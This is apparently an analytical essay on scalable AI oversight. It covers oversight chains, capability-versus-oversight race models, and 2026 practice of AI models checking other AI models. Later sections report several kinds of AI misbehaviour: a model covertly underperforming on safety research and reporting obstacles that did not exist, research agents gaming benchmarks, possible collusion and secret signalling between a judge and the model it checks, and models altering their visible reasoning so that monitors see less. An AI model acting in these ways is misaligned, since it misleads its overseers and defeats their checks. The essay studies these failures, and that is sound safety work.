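Christiano's answer has two parts, which he says are both hard. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer, produced by the previous round of amplification, can see into the weaker system's thinking. The two could share weights, so that what one has learned is available to the other. The second is a set of methods for finding situations in which a system would behave very badly, or for proving that there are none. He says he would largely give up hope for the approach if someone convinced him that either part was impossible.

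Yudkowsky sees more promise in exact imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, with no hidden behavior of its own. But he doubts that anyone could build one safely, because imitating something exactly takes more ability than outperforming it. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be dangerous, and an imperfect imitation could differ from the person in any way that people cannot detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible. His proposal allows imitations that make many mistakes, as long as they never start searching for harmful results.

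The two also agree that the method must not slow an AI system down too much. Yudkowsky says that a slowdown of 20 to 1 might be acceptable but a million to 1 would not, since less careful developers would build theirs first. Christiano thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. The toy experiments doubled the computation, which is well within both limits, but they included neither informed oversight nor a search for worst cases.

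### What it means to stay aligned while growing stronger

Another critic objected that "aligned" only has meaning relative to what a system can do. In the critic's example, a reward matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A weak agent that pursues it does only good, so it passes the same reward to a stronger agent, which passes it to a stronger one still. Eventually an agent is powerful enough to push the world into circumstances where the reward no longer matches human happiness. The goal stayed the same throughout, so alignment was not lost at any particular step.

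Christiano replies that an agent is aligned if it tries its best to do what people want, whatever its abilities. An aligned agent choosing its successor's goal would have to consider what the successor could do with that goal. If it passed on a goal that would plainly be disastrous for a stronger agent to pursue, it would not be doing its best. He adds that an agent might still fail because it lacks ability or behaves badly in unfamiliar situations, and that it is reasonable to ask whether his concept of alignment makes sense at all.

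This reply depends on each agent anticipating the dangers of a more capable one, which is difficult if, as Yudkowsky argues, people cannot predict what a smarter system will think of. Small steps make this easier, because a slightly stronger successor has few options that its predecessor could not have considered.

In a 2022 discussion, Christiano faced a related challenge. Suppose human supervisors with AI help can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead. An AI planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that leads to disaster only after a year, and the supervisors approve it.

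Christiano asked how the planner had learned to look years ahead, and why the supervising AI had not learned the same thing. In his design, both are parts of a single model and see the same data. Training rewards the planner for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers about plans, so whatever improves the planner's understanding should be available to the supervisor.

Christiano's opponent answered that the planner would learn from acting in the world and could find new methods that nobody had trained into it. The planner might also start relying on notes and outside tools, and the combined system could pursue goals that inspecting the model would not reveal. Christiano responded that the supervisor would also see the results of those actions, and would judge any plan to build or join a larger system before approving it.

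Christiano's argument about learning is stronger, since his opponent never identified anything that a planner could learn but a supervisor sharing its model could not. But even if the shared model contains some piece of knowledge, the supervisor may not use it when answering. Christiano said his own research concentrates on this problem, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

### The arithmetic of a chain

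In amplification, the overseer is stronger than the model it trains. Engels and colleagues study a harder arrangement, nested scalable oversight, in which every overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, so oversight must succeed at every step for the chain to work.

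Suppose the chain has n links and has to cover a total gap of D points of general ability, so that each link covers s = D/n. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the task when both sides have the general ability of the first overseer, and let m_G and m_H be the overseer's and the system's slopes, as before. Counting links from j = 0, the overseer's lead in each link is

lead = A + m_G × s × j − m_H × s × (j + 1)

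The Elo formula turns each lead into a chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives the chance for the whole chain:

P = product over all n links of 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Take an advantage of 400 points and slopes of 1 for both sides. The lead is then 400 − s in every link. For a total gap of 400 points, the results are:

| Number of links | Overseer's lead in each link | Success in each link | Success of the chain |
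|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Shorter steps make each link safer but require more links. Here, two links give the chain its best chance of success. The lead can never exceed 400, so even an infinitely small step has a 9% chance of failure, and the chain's chance of success approaches zero as the number of links grows.

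Engels and colleagues show that the best step is about 174 points when overseers have a very large advantage. Failures are then so rare that the chain's total risk is close to the number of links times the risk in each. Halving the step doubles the number of links, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk per link by more than half. When overseer and system are evenly matched at the same general ability (A = 0), or the system has the advantage, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success. A single 400-point step then succeeds at most 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps together succeed at most 6% of the time.

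A chain can therefore help a great deal over a short distance but less over a long one. In the example with a 400-point advantage, a single step across a total gap of 4,000 points would succeed about once in a billion attempts. The best chain has 20 links and succeeds about 0.4% of the time, so oversight still almost always fails despite the large improvement.

### How fast the risk has to fall

With equal slopes and equal steps, every link carries the same risk, so a long enough chain is almost certain to fail. The result changes if overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee. The next table keeps the 400-point advantage and the 200-point steps but varies the slopes:

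| Links | Total gap | Both slopes 1 | Overseer 1.5, system 1 | Overseer 1, system 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 65% | 32% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25% | 54% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 6% | 52% | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 52% | Almost 0 |

When the overseer's slope is 1.5, its lead grows by 100 points with each link, so the chance of success levels off near 52% however long the chain becomes. The first two links account for most of the risk, and all the links after the tenth together lower the chance of success by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

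Keeping the gap between each overseer and the next system constant is therefore not enough. As long as no link is certain to fail, an endless chain has some chance of success exactly when its links' failure probabilities add up to a finite number. These probabilities can fall towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that none of the first 99 links fails is 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the chain grows. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the chance that no link fails never drops below 50%.

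Under the Elo formula, a lead that grows by a steady amount per link is enough to meet this condition. Once the overseer is well ahead, each further 400 points of lead cuts the risk by a factor of ten, so the lead has to grow by only somewhat more than 400 points each time the chain becomes ten times as long. But if the overseer's slope is the lower of the two, its lead shrinks with each link, and an endless chain of equal steps cannot meet the condition, whatever the step size.

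A finite chain can be made reliable with a large enough lead. With a 1,200-point advantage instead of 400, the 20-link chain with equal slopes would succeed about 94% of the time. To limit failures to one in 10,000 chains of that length, every link would need a lead of about 2,120 points.

### Estimates from the four games

Engels and colleagues put the slopes and starting points from their oversight games into the formula. For each game, they chose the number of links that worked best for a total gap of 400 points:

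| Game | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could reach 50% by guessing. In a 20-link chain, such guesses would all be right about once in a million attempts. The estimates for the other games fall further as the total gap grows, although overseers in Mafia and Wargames have steeper slopes than their adversaries. A steeper slope helps most in later links, but oversight has to succeed in the early links first. In Backdoor Code, where adversaries have the steeper slope, two links are best over a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger gaps.

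These figures are extrapolations because Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off beyond the narrow range of abilities they measured. They also played only single games, not chains.

Multiplying the links' chances together assumes that they fail independently, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between links could either compound errors or reduce them. If all 20 links held or failed together because they relied on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 76% chance of being true, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 0.4%. Shared weaknesses are less damaging in a chain where every link has to hold than among several checkers meant to catch one another's mistakes. But dependence can also make a chain less reliable, because an overseer that passed its own check with a slight fault may be a poorer judge of the next system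 than the game results suggest, and it may approve the same fault.

The formula also treats every failure as final. If people notice a failed link before it does harm, they can discard the new model and train another. In the 20-link example, catching half of all failures and trying again would raise the chance of success from 0.4% to about 5%. Catching 99% of them would raise it to about 94%, provided each new attempt is independent of earlier ones. A developer may therefore gain more from learning to recognise failures than from finding the best number of links.

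Even after one chain succeeds, a later one can fail if developers keep building new systems. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having avoided any permanent loss of control falls to one half. If each chain fails 1% of the time, the half-life is the time it takes to run about 69 chains. Doubling the time between chains doubles the half-life without making any chain safer.

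### Step gap and total gap

The step gap is the difference in ability between one overseer and the next system. The total gap is the difference between the first overseer, usually a person, and the last system. If the step gap stays at 200 points, the total gap still grows to 2,000 points after 10 links and 20,000 after 100. The ability of the person at the start is fixed, like that of the overseer in Yudkowsky's argument.

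One view is that this does not matter, because nobody in the chain ever has to judge a system far beyond their own level. In the comments on the 2018 exchange, Christiano objects that pessimists tend to assume a huge gap between the system being trained and its overseer. He considers such a gap unreasonable even if amplification fails, since developers could still use an overseer only slightly less capable than the new system. Other chains of trust work without a direct comparison between their two ends. A shop's scale can be accurate although nobody has ever compared it with the national standard of mass, because an inspector tested it with weights that a laboratory had checked.

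The opposing view is that a chain of overseers, each only slightly smarter than the last, does not by itself solve the problem of overseeing a much smarter system. Yudkowsky asks whether a country could avoid corrupt leaders if voters elected representatives only slightly smarter than themselves, who elected slightly smarter ones, and so on up to the head of government. He answers that the chain would help only if someone also knew how to make each relationship harder to corrupt, and that the protection would then come mainly from that knowledge.

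The chain formula partly supports both positions. The total gap affects the result only through the number of links and the lead in each one. In the examples above, the same 4,000-point gap gives a success rate of 0.4%, 52% or 94%, depending on the slopes and the starting advantage. A chain of reliable links can therefore cross a gap that no single overseer could. But dividing the gap does not alone make the links reliable, and when the system has the advantage at equal ability, adding links makes failure more likely.

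The formula leaves out what the first overseer failed to notice or express. In the theory of weak-to-strong training, the first teacher's errors limit every later student that learns only from labels. A chain of overseers has the same weakness if each one learns what people want only from the one before. Each overseer could then succeed by its own standard while the last system pursued a goal that left out something important.

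Amplification reduces this risk by including the person in every round, where they can correct an answer that reflects the wrong values. But the person doesn't see more of the work as it grows. With three subquestions per round, the person training model 10 still reads only three answers, each of which condenses the work of 9,841 people. Leike and colleagues say that in their own proposal, too, the user does a shrinking share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to AI systems.

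A person can still check a chain of overseers by comparing their own judgments with the last overseer's on questions that both can answer. If the judgments differ and the person still disagrees after hearing the overseer's reasons, something has probably gone wrong in the chain. The shop's customers can run a similar test by weighing something whose weight they know. The test is weaker for AI, because an AI overseer may recognise that someone is testing it, which a scale cannot do, and because the judgments that matter most may be the ones that the person cannot make.

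## Growth models for the race between capability and oversight

A developer who uses one model to check the next also has to train, test and deploy the checker, and newer systems keep improving in the meantime. In the simplest model of this delay, the overseer is the best system of D months ago. If capability doubles every T months, then

C/O = 2^(D/T).

With a delay of 8 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the newest system is two doublings ahead of its overseer, so the ratio of their capabilities is 4. If capability starts doubling every month and the delay stays the same, the system is eight doublings ahead and the ratio is 256. In the toy function, the overseer's chance of success falls from 20% to 0.4%.

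Steady exponential growth keeps the ratio at 4, however capable both sides become. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio falls towards 1, because eight months of progress is a shrinking part of the total. The ratio rises, and oversight gets worse, only when growth is faster than exponential. To keep the ratio at 4 after doublings speed up to one a month, the developer would have to shorten the delay to two months.

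An overseer may also have advantages that an older model alone lacks, such as many copies, more time or access to the newer system's reasoning. If these make it 100 times as strong, its chance of success is 96% when capability doubles every four months, but only 28% when capability doubles every month.

### Delays in months and in generations

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He notes that faster progress would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer that lags behind the system it checks. Ord also distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next.

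Ord describes a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If an overseer is always one doubling behind, the AI is always twice as fast as the overseer. If the overseer is instead always six months behind, the AI is 1.25 times as fast after two years, twice as fast after three and a half years, and 51 times as fast about four days before the four years are up.

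Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, since training runs and chip production take time. With a lower limit on generation time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, but it can still grow faster than exponentially, though only if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than before. These growing gaps would make oversight harder for an overseer from the previous generation.

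Li and colleagues prove a version of this result for a model in which each improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and their illustrative growth values, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. Ignoring constants, this means capability is raised to the power 1.386 every three months. An overseer three months behind with a strength of 1,000 would then check a system with a capability of about 14,000, or 14 times its own strength. When the overseer's strength reached a million, the system's capability would be about 207 million, or 207 times the overseer's strength.

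### An equation for each side

In the lag model, the overseer improves only because older systems do. But researchers can also develop better oversight methods, and AI can help them. Li and colleagues model this as a race in which AI workers do all the research. A fixed share of them works on oversight and the rest work on capability:

growth of A = c × A^(1 − β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

growth of S = c_S × S^(1 − β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

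- A is AI capability, which corresponds to C, and S is the capability of oversight, which corresponds to O. S covers alignment, control and monitoring.
- kA is the size of the AI workforce. Better software gets more work out of the same computers, so the workforce grows with A, and k converts capability into workers.
- θ is the share of the workforce assigned to oversight.
- λ and λ_S are the returns to labour. Doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of capability research by 2^λ and of oversight research by 2^(λ_S).
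- β and β_S describe how quickly further progress gets harder as earlier progress accumulates.
- c and c_S are constants that set the overall speed.

The difference λ − β, which Li and colleagues call ε, determines whether capability growth accelerates. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling of capability then raises its percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 24% less time. In their illustration, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would take less than 17 months in total. Real capability would not become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

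### Four outcomes of the race

Let ε_S be λ_S − β_S, the same difference for oversight. The theorem describes what happens to S as A grows without limit. In the examples below, A and S both start at 1 and initially grow at the same speed.

| Outcome | Condition | Example | S when A = 1,000 | S when A = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight stalls | λ_S is below ε | λ_S = 0.2, β_S = 1 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
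| Oversight grows without limit but falls behind | λ_S is at least ε, and ε_S is below ε | λ_S = 1, β_S = 1 | 110 | 7,500 |
| The ratio settles at a constant | ε_S equals ε | λ_S = 1.40, β_S = 1.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Oversight pulls ahead | ε_S is above ε | λ_S = 1.40, β_S = 0.5 | 282,000 | 320 billion |

In the stalling example, S never rises above 6.3. The oversight workforce grows without limit, but doubling it speeds up the research by only 15%, and each doubling of capability takes 24% less time than the one before. Oversight therefore makes about 12% less progress during each doubling of capability than during the previous one, so its total progress is finite. Li and colleagues' model reaches the fixed-overseer limit even though its overseer can grow, because returns to oversight research are low and capability growth accelerates.

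When λ_S and β_S are both 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of oversight research. Oversight then gains about 53% more during each doubling of capability than during the previous one, but it would need to gain 100% more to keep up. In the toy function, oversight's chance of success falls from about 10% when A is 1,000 to 0.7% when A is a million.

In the example where oversight pulls ahead, extra labour helps both kinds of research equally, but oversight research gets harder about half as quickly as capability research. S then grows roughly as the square of A, and the chance of success rises from 99.6% to more than 99.999%.

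Whenever λ_S is above ε, the equations give a simple joint path:

S grows in proportion to A^((λ_S − ε)/β_S).

The ratio of oversight to capability stays constant if this exponent is exactly 1. The race model therefore replaces an assumed relation between O and C with one that depends on how productive the two kinds of research are.

### What a larger share for oversight can change

The share θ multiplies the speed of each kind of research by a constant. As A grows, a difference between the exponents eventually outweighs any constant, so the choice of a fixed share does not affect which of the four outcomes occurs. In the stalling example, raising oversight's share from 50% to 90% raises the limit of S from 6.3 to 57, but S still stalls.

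The share of workers assigned to oversight affects when capability would become infinite. If that would take 16.65 months with every worker assigned to capability, it would take about 44 months with half of them assigned to oversight.

The exception is when ε_S equals ε, because oversight's share of the workforce, θ, then sets the final ratio of S to A. If both kinds of research have the same exponents and constants, S/A approaches (θ/(1 − θ))^1.386. With 10% of the workforce on oversight, S ends up at about one twenty-first of A. With an equal split, S ends up equal to A. Oversight would need about 96.5% of the workforce to reach the 99-fold lead that gives a 99% chance of success in the toy function.

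Li and colleagues warn against concluding that fixed safety spending is useless. A policy can improve oversight over any finite period and give people more time to intervene, even if it changes nothing in the limit. In the stalling example, when capability A is 1,000, S is about 42 with a 90% share and less than 5 with a 50% share. If people stopped there, the ninefold difference in S could matter more than the limit.

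### Slower growth may not be enough

A developer could also move more of the workforce to oversight as capability rises. Li and colleagues calculate that, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, growth becomes exponential instead of runaway if oversight's share of the workforce reaches 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times.

They also give an example in which this succeeds but oversight still fails to keep up. They set λ = 2 and β = 1 for capability and let its share of the workforce fall as 1/√A, so A grows exponentially. They set λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2 for oversight, so oversight gets harder quickly. If A and S both start at 1, S is about 16 when A reaches 148 and about 208 when A reaches 22,000, by which time 99% of the workforce is on oversight. In the long run, S grows only as the square root of A, and the toy function goes to zero.

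Capability growth might also fail to accelerate even if no policy slows it. The values 1.40 and 1.01 are central estimates by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Growth accelerates only if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and that experiments' growing need for computing power could prevent the acceleration.

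Other estimates are lower. An earlier study put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, where the data are best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a different test for the present, when research is only partly automated. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, added about 15% to research effort. A rough calculation from the past two years puts the actual increase below that threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching it.

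If r is 1 or less, oversight can't stall in the race model as long as extra labour helps it at all, because there is always more time. But it can still fall behind. The formula for the joint path also holds in this case, so with λ = 0.83, β = 1, λ_S = 0.5 and β_S = 1, S grows only as A to the power 0.67. Slower growth gives people more time at each level of capability, but oversight research also has to be productive enough to keep up.

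### What nobody has measured

No one has measured λ_S or β_S, and Li and colleagues suggest measuring them alongside the oversight budget. One reason to expect low returns, given by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, is that safety is harder to measure than capability. A capability researcher can usually see whether a change improved a test score, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a failed safety method look successful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies use staff surveys and controlled trials to compare how much AI speeds up safety and capability research. They also propose reviewing past work to count the errors that oversight missed. Several years of results could show whether the two kinds of research respond differently to AI labour, though they would not give the exponents directly.

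Li and colleagues also say that using S/A to measure whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption. Judging by the slopes in Engels and colleagues' oversight games, a constant ratio may be more or less than oversight needs. If general ability helps overseers twice as much as it helps the systems they check, oversight would be good enough in the example where S grows roughly as A^0.61, even though S falls ever further behind A.

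The race model also assumes that AI workers assigned to oversight improve it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan in which copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to align the next agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. People hand over more of the research with each generation. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, and small gaps between generations are meant to keep each new problem within the previous agent's abilities. If an agent is scheming, more of its labour could reduce S.

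*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) objects that people cannot fully automate alignment research, because building the AI that takes it over is itself alignment work, and the last such work people would do. After that, the outcome depends on whether they aligned the initial system correctly. This objection is strong against automating all of the research at once but weaker against a gradual transfer, in which people can still compare results and correct the system. On the accelerating paths in these models, however, people have less and less time to do so.

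### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety approach, which relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, research effort and data increase. The approach does not assume that capabilities rise this way over calendar time, because AI could speed up research and so increase the inputs very quickly.

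If the assumption holds, a safety method does not have to work on arbitrarily capable systems, so the plan doesn't need to solve the fixed-overseer limit. Developers can prepare for the capabilities they expect over the next few increases in scale, test their methods on each new system, and correct mistakes before the next one. Overseers still have to improve, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety.

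They give four grounds for the assumption:

- **History:** Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. When researchers divide a problem into many parts, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.
- **Broad tests:** Average performance over many tasks tends to be predictable. One team predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power.
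- **Narrow tests:** Sudden gains on single tasks do occur, but they rarely take a model from chance to over 90% accuracy. Shah and colleagues found only a few such cases, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two they describe involved roughly ten times as much computing power as the earlier model, or more.
- **Lack of a convincing mechanism:** They think thresholds in reasoning ability are the best argument for future jumps. But other technologies have thresholds too, and their progress is still mostly gradual.

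Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They acknowledge that a new kind of AI could break the pattern, and that people outside a company might find a way to get much more out of a model already in use. Some apparent jumps disappear when researchers choose a smoother measure, such as partial credit instead of right or wrong. But Shah and colleagues note that people often care about the measure that jumps, and that researchers may learn only afterwards which smoother measure to use.

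Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden capability gains does not necessarily conflict with this. Shah and colleagues agree that feedback loops could make progress extremely fast in calendar time. They dispute only that capability would jump relative to the inputs.

Continuity is also compatible with all four outcomes of the race model, because capability rises smoothly with research effort in each, including the one where oversight stalls. In reply to a related concern, Shah and colleagues argue that a jump that looks abrupt in calendar time would look less so when compared with the amount of AI labour that had gone into preparing for it. Their reply depends on that labour improving safety methods fast enough, which in turn depends on the unmeasured values of λ_S and β_S.

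Smooth progress can still produce large differences between one released model and the next. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could lead to larger gains per release, so society would never experience the intermediate systems or learn from the harm they cause. A developer can reduce this problem by pausing to test partly trained versions and by replacing the overseer more often. Competition would make both harder, since each pause takes time.

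### Last year's model as judge

Shah and colleagues suggest applying the lag model directly by having the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, judge the next. They call this bootstrapping. The judge would usually be weaker and cheaper to run than the system it checks, so it could review far more outputs than people can. It would have to ask for help when unsure.

They consider the method suitable for training an aligned system, as long as the judge itself is aligned and does its best. It is less suitable as a safeguard in case that training fails, because a misaligned judge might collude with the system by not reporting its bad behaviour. Developers can test whether weaker judges are capable of colluding at all. For stronger judges, they can insert artificial examples of bad behaviour and check whether the judge reports them. A colluding judge would have to stay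 silent almost every time, since reporting even half the cases would probably expose the system. Rewording the system's outputs before the judge sees them would also make secret signals harder to send.

These tests work only if the judge can't tell artificial examples from real ones. The judge and the system could also agree on a rare signal that never appears in the tests, although Shah and colleagues think this would be hard to arrange.

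Even an honest judge can pass on its errors, as in any chain of overseers, and developers do not yet have a fully aligned model to start from. The errors need not grow with each generation, because a more capable model may also be better at finding situations in which it would behave badly, and developers can use those situations to train the next one. But this corrects only faults that the model or its developers can recognise once they see them, and a shorter delay between judge and system would not help with the other faults.

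## Which path AI development has followed so far

During 2026, developers increasingly had AI systems review the work of other AI systems, so part of the overseer improved with each new model. The people in charge did not improve as quickly, and each became responsible for far more AI work. A single value of O would not show this difference between the AI and human parts of the overseer.

### Which models check which

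Shah and colleagues proposed a previous-generation model as the judge, but some developers now check a model's work with another copy of the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do alignment research while other copies checked their code. At OpenAI, a researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first copy had produced. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes this remark and roon's recollection that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

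Zeeb (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* that Astra was the first OpenAI release to be supervised in training by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July and announced Astra at the start of September, according to Bensinger (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

| System under review | AI checker | Gap between them |
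|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 agents doing research | Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra's output | Another copy of GPT-6 Astra | None |
| GPT-6 Astra during training | Earlier OpenAI models | Probably one release or more |

The last row is the least certain because Zeeb writes for a software vendor and "supervised" could mean anything from spotting crashed runs to grading answers.

In all three cases the checker is close in ability to the system, so the fixed-overseer limit describes AI overseers poorly. But equal ability gives only an even chance in the toy function, and a copy is likely to share the original's mistakes. If both are wrong 10% of the time and κ, the overlap between their mistakes, is 0.9, the checker misses 91% of the system's errors. A copy may be better at catching deliberate rule-breaking, which takes attention more than extra ability.

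*Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, states that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is plausible if "protocols" means methods like debate or amplification, since OpenAI's monitors work more simply, by reading its agents' activity and raising alarms. But the paper also cites the 2022 definition of scalable oversight, supervising systems that may outperform people, and under that definition the claim is too strong. AI monitors already do part of that job inside OpenAI, and if Zeeb is right that earlier models supervised Astra's training, that would be a clear counterexample.

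### Failures that a benchmark can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five AI agents tried to correct it in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a description of it, then had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train the model. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

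Several rules made the scores hard to game. The agents never saw the test questions. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve results on all of them because its score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark does not improve. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, and they kept one further benchmark secret from the agents.

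For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers tested further also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which is consistent with the experiments on overoptimization.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, at about $4 an hour per agent. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored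 above zero. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, that version scored close to the released model on the same ten failures.

The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 research attempts, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. These are only the cases the monitors caught, and the monitors were copies of the model they were checking.

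AI labour raised O here by producing better safety training than experienced people had proposed. But people had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and built tests for them. The agents could improve the training as fast as they could run experiments because they did not have to improve the tests.

### Judging research without a benchmark

Much safety research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

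Another researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, close enough that luck could explain the difference.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models or rule out modest progress. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

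The human standard is uncertain too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the benchmark covers the cases where experts agree most. On harder cases, there may be no reliable human verdict for a model to learn. On this task, a rise in C has not visibly raised O, even though the judges are among the most capable models available.

### Poor work that the monitors missed

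AI systems can also do safety research badly without disclosing it. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on AI sabotage stalled for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

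IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the investigation, describes the main test. OpenAI took the same code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the work looked like either safety research or capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what explained the gap:

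| Runs included | Gap in completed items, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that detected every stated decision to hold back would therefore have accounted for only 0.3 of the 5 points left after refusals. Brief ethical doubt was a much better warning sign, but it is too common to make a good alarm. It appeared in 7.9% of Astra's safety-related reasoning in everyday use at OpenAI, while an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in only 0.25% of safety requests.

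OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation for the model's covert underperformance is excessive caution, since many of the tasks involved things like training a model to evade monitors. An open refusal would have been much less harmful, because the researchers would have known about it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes OpenAI's findings at length, includes the same objection from the alignment researcher Neel Nanda, who says an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

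An AI overseer may have contributed to the problem. The gap grew from almost zero to six points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one of the automated graders rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the increase. If it did, Astra learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, a familiar failure of proxy rewards.

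OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the affected sessions, and people found it because they were using the model for real work. They had evidence that another model could finish the same task, which a monitor reading only one session lacks. A developer could give monitors this evidence by routinely running a sample of tasks on two models, though this would require more computing power.

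### Monitors that can see less

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before it acts. This evidence is becoming less dependable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often OpenAI's models followed instructions to change their visible reasoning, for reasoning of moderate length:

| Model | Share of cases in which it changed its reasoning as instructed |
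|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

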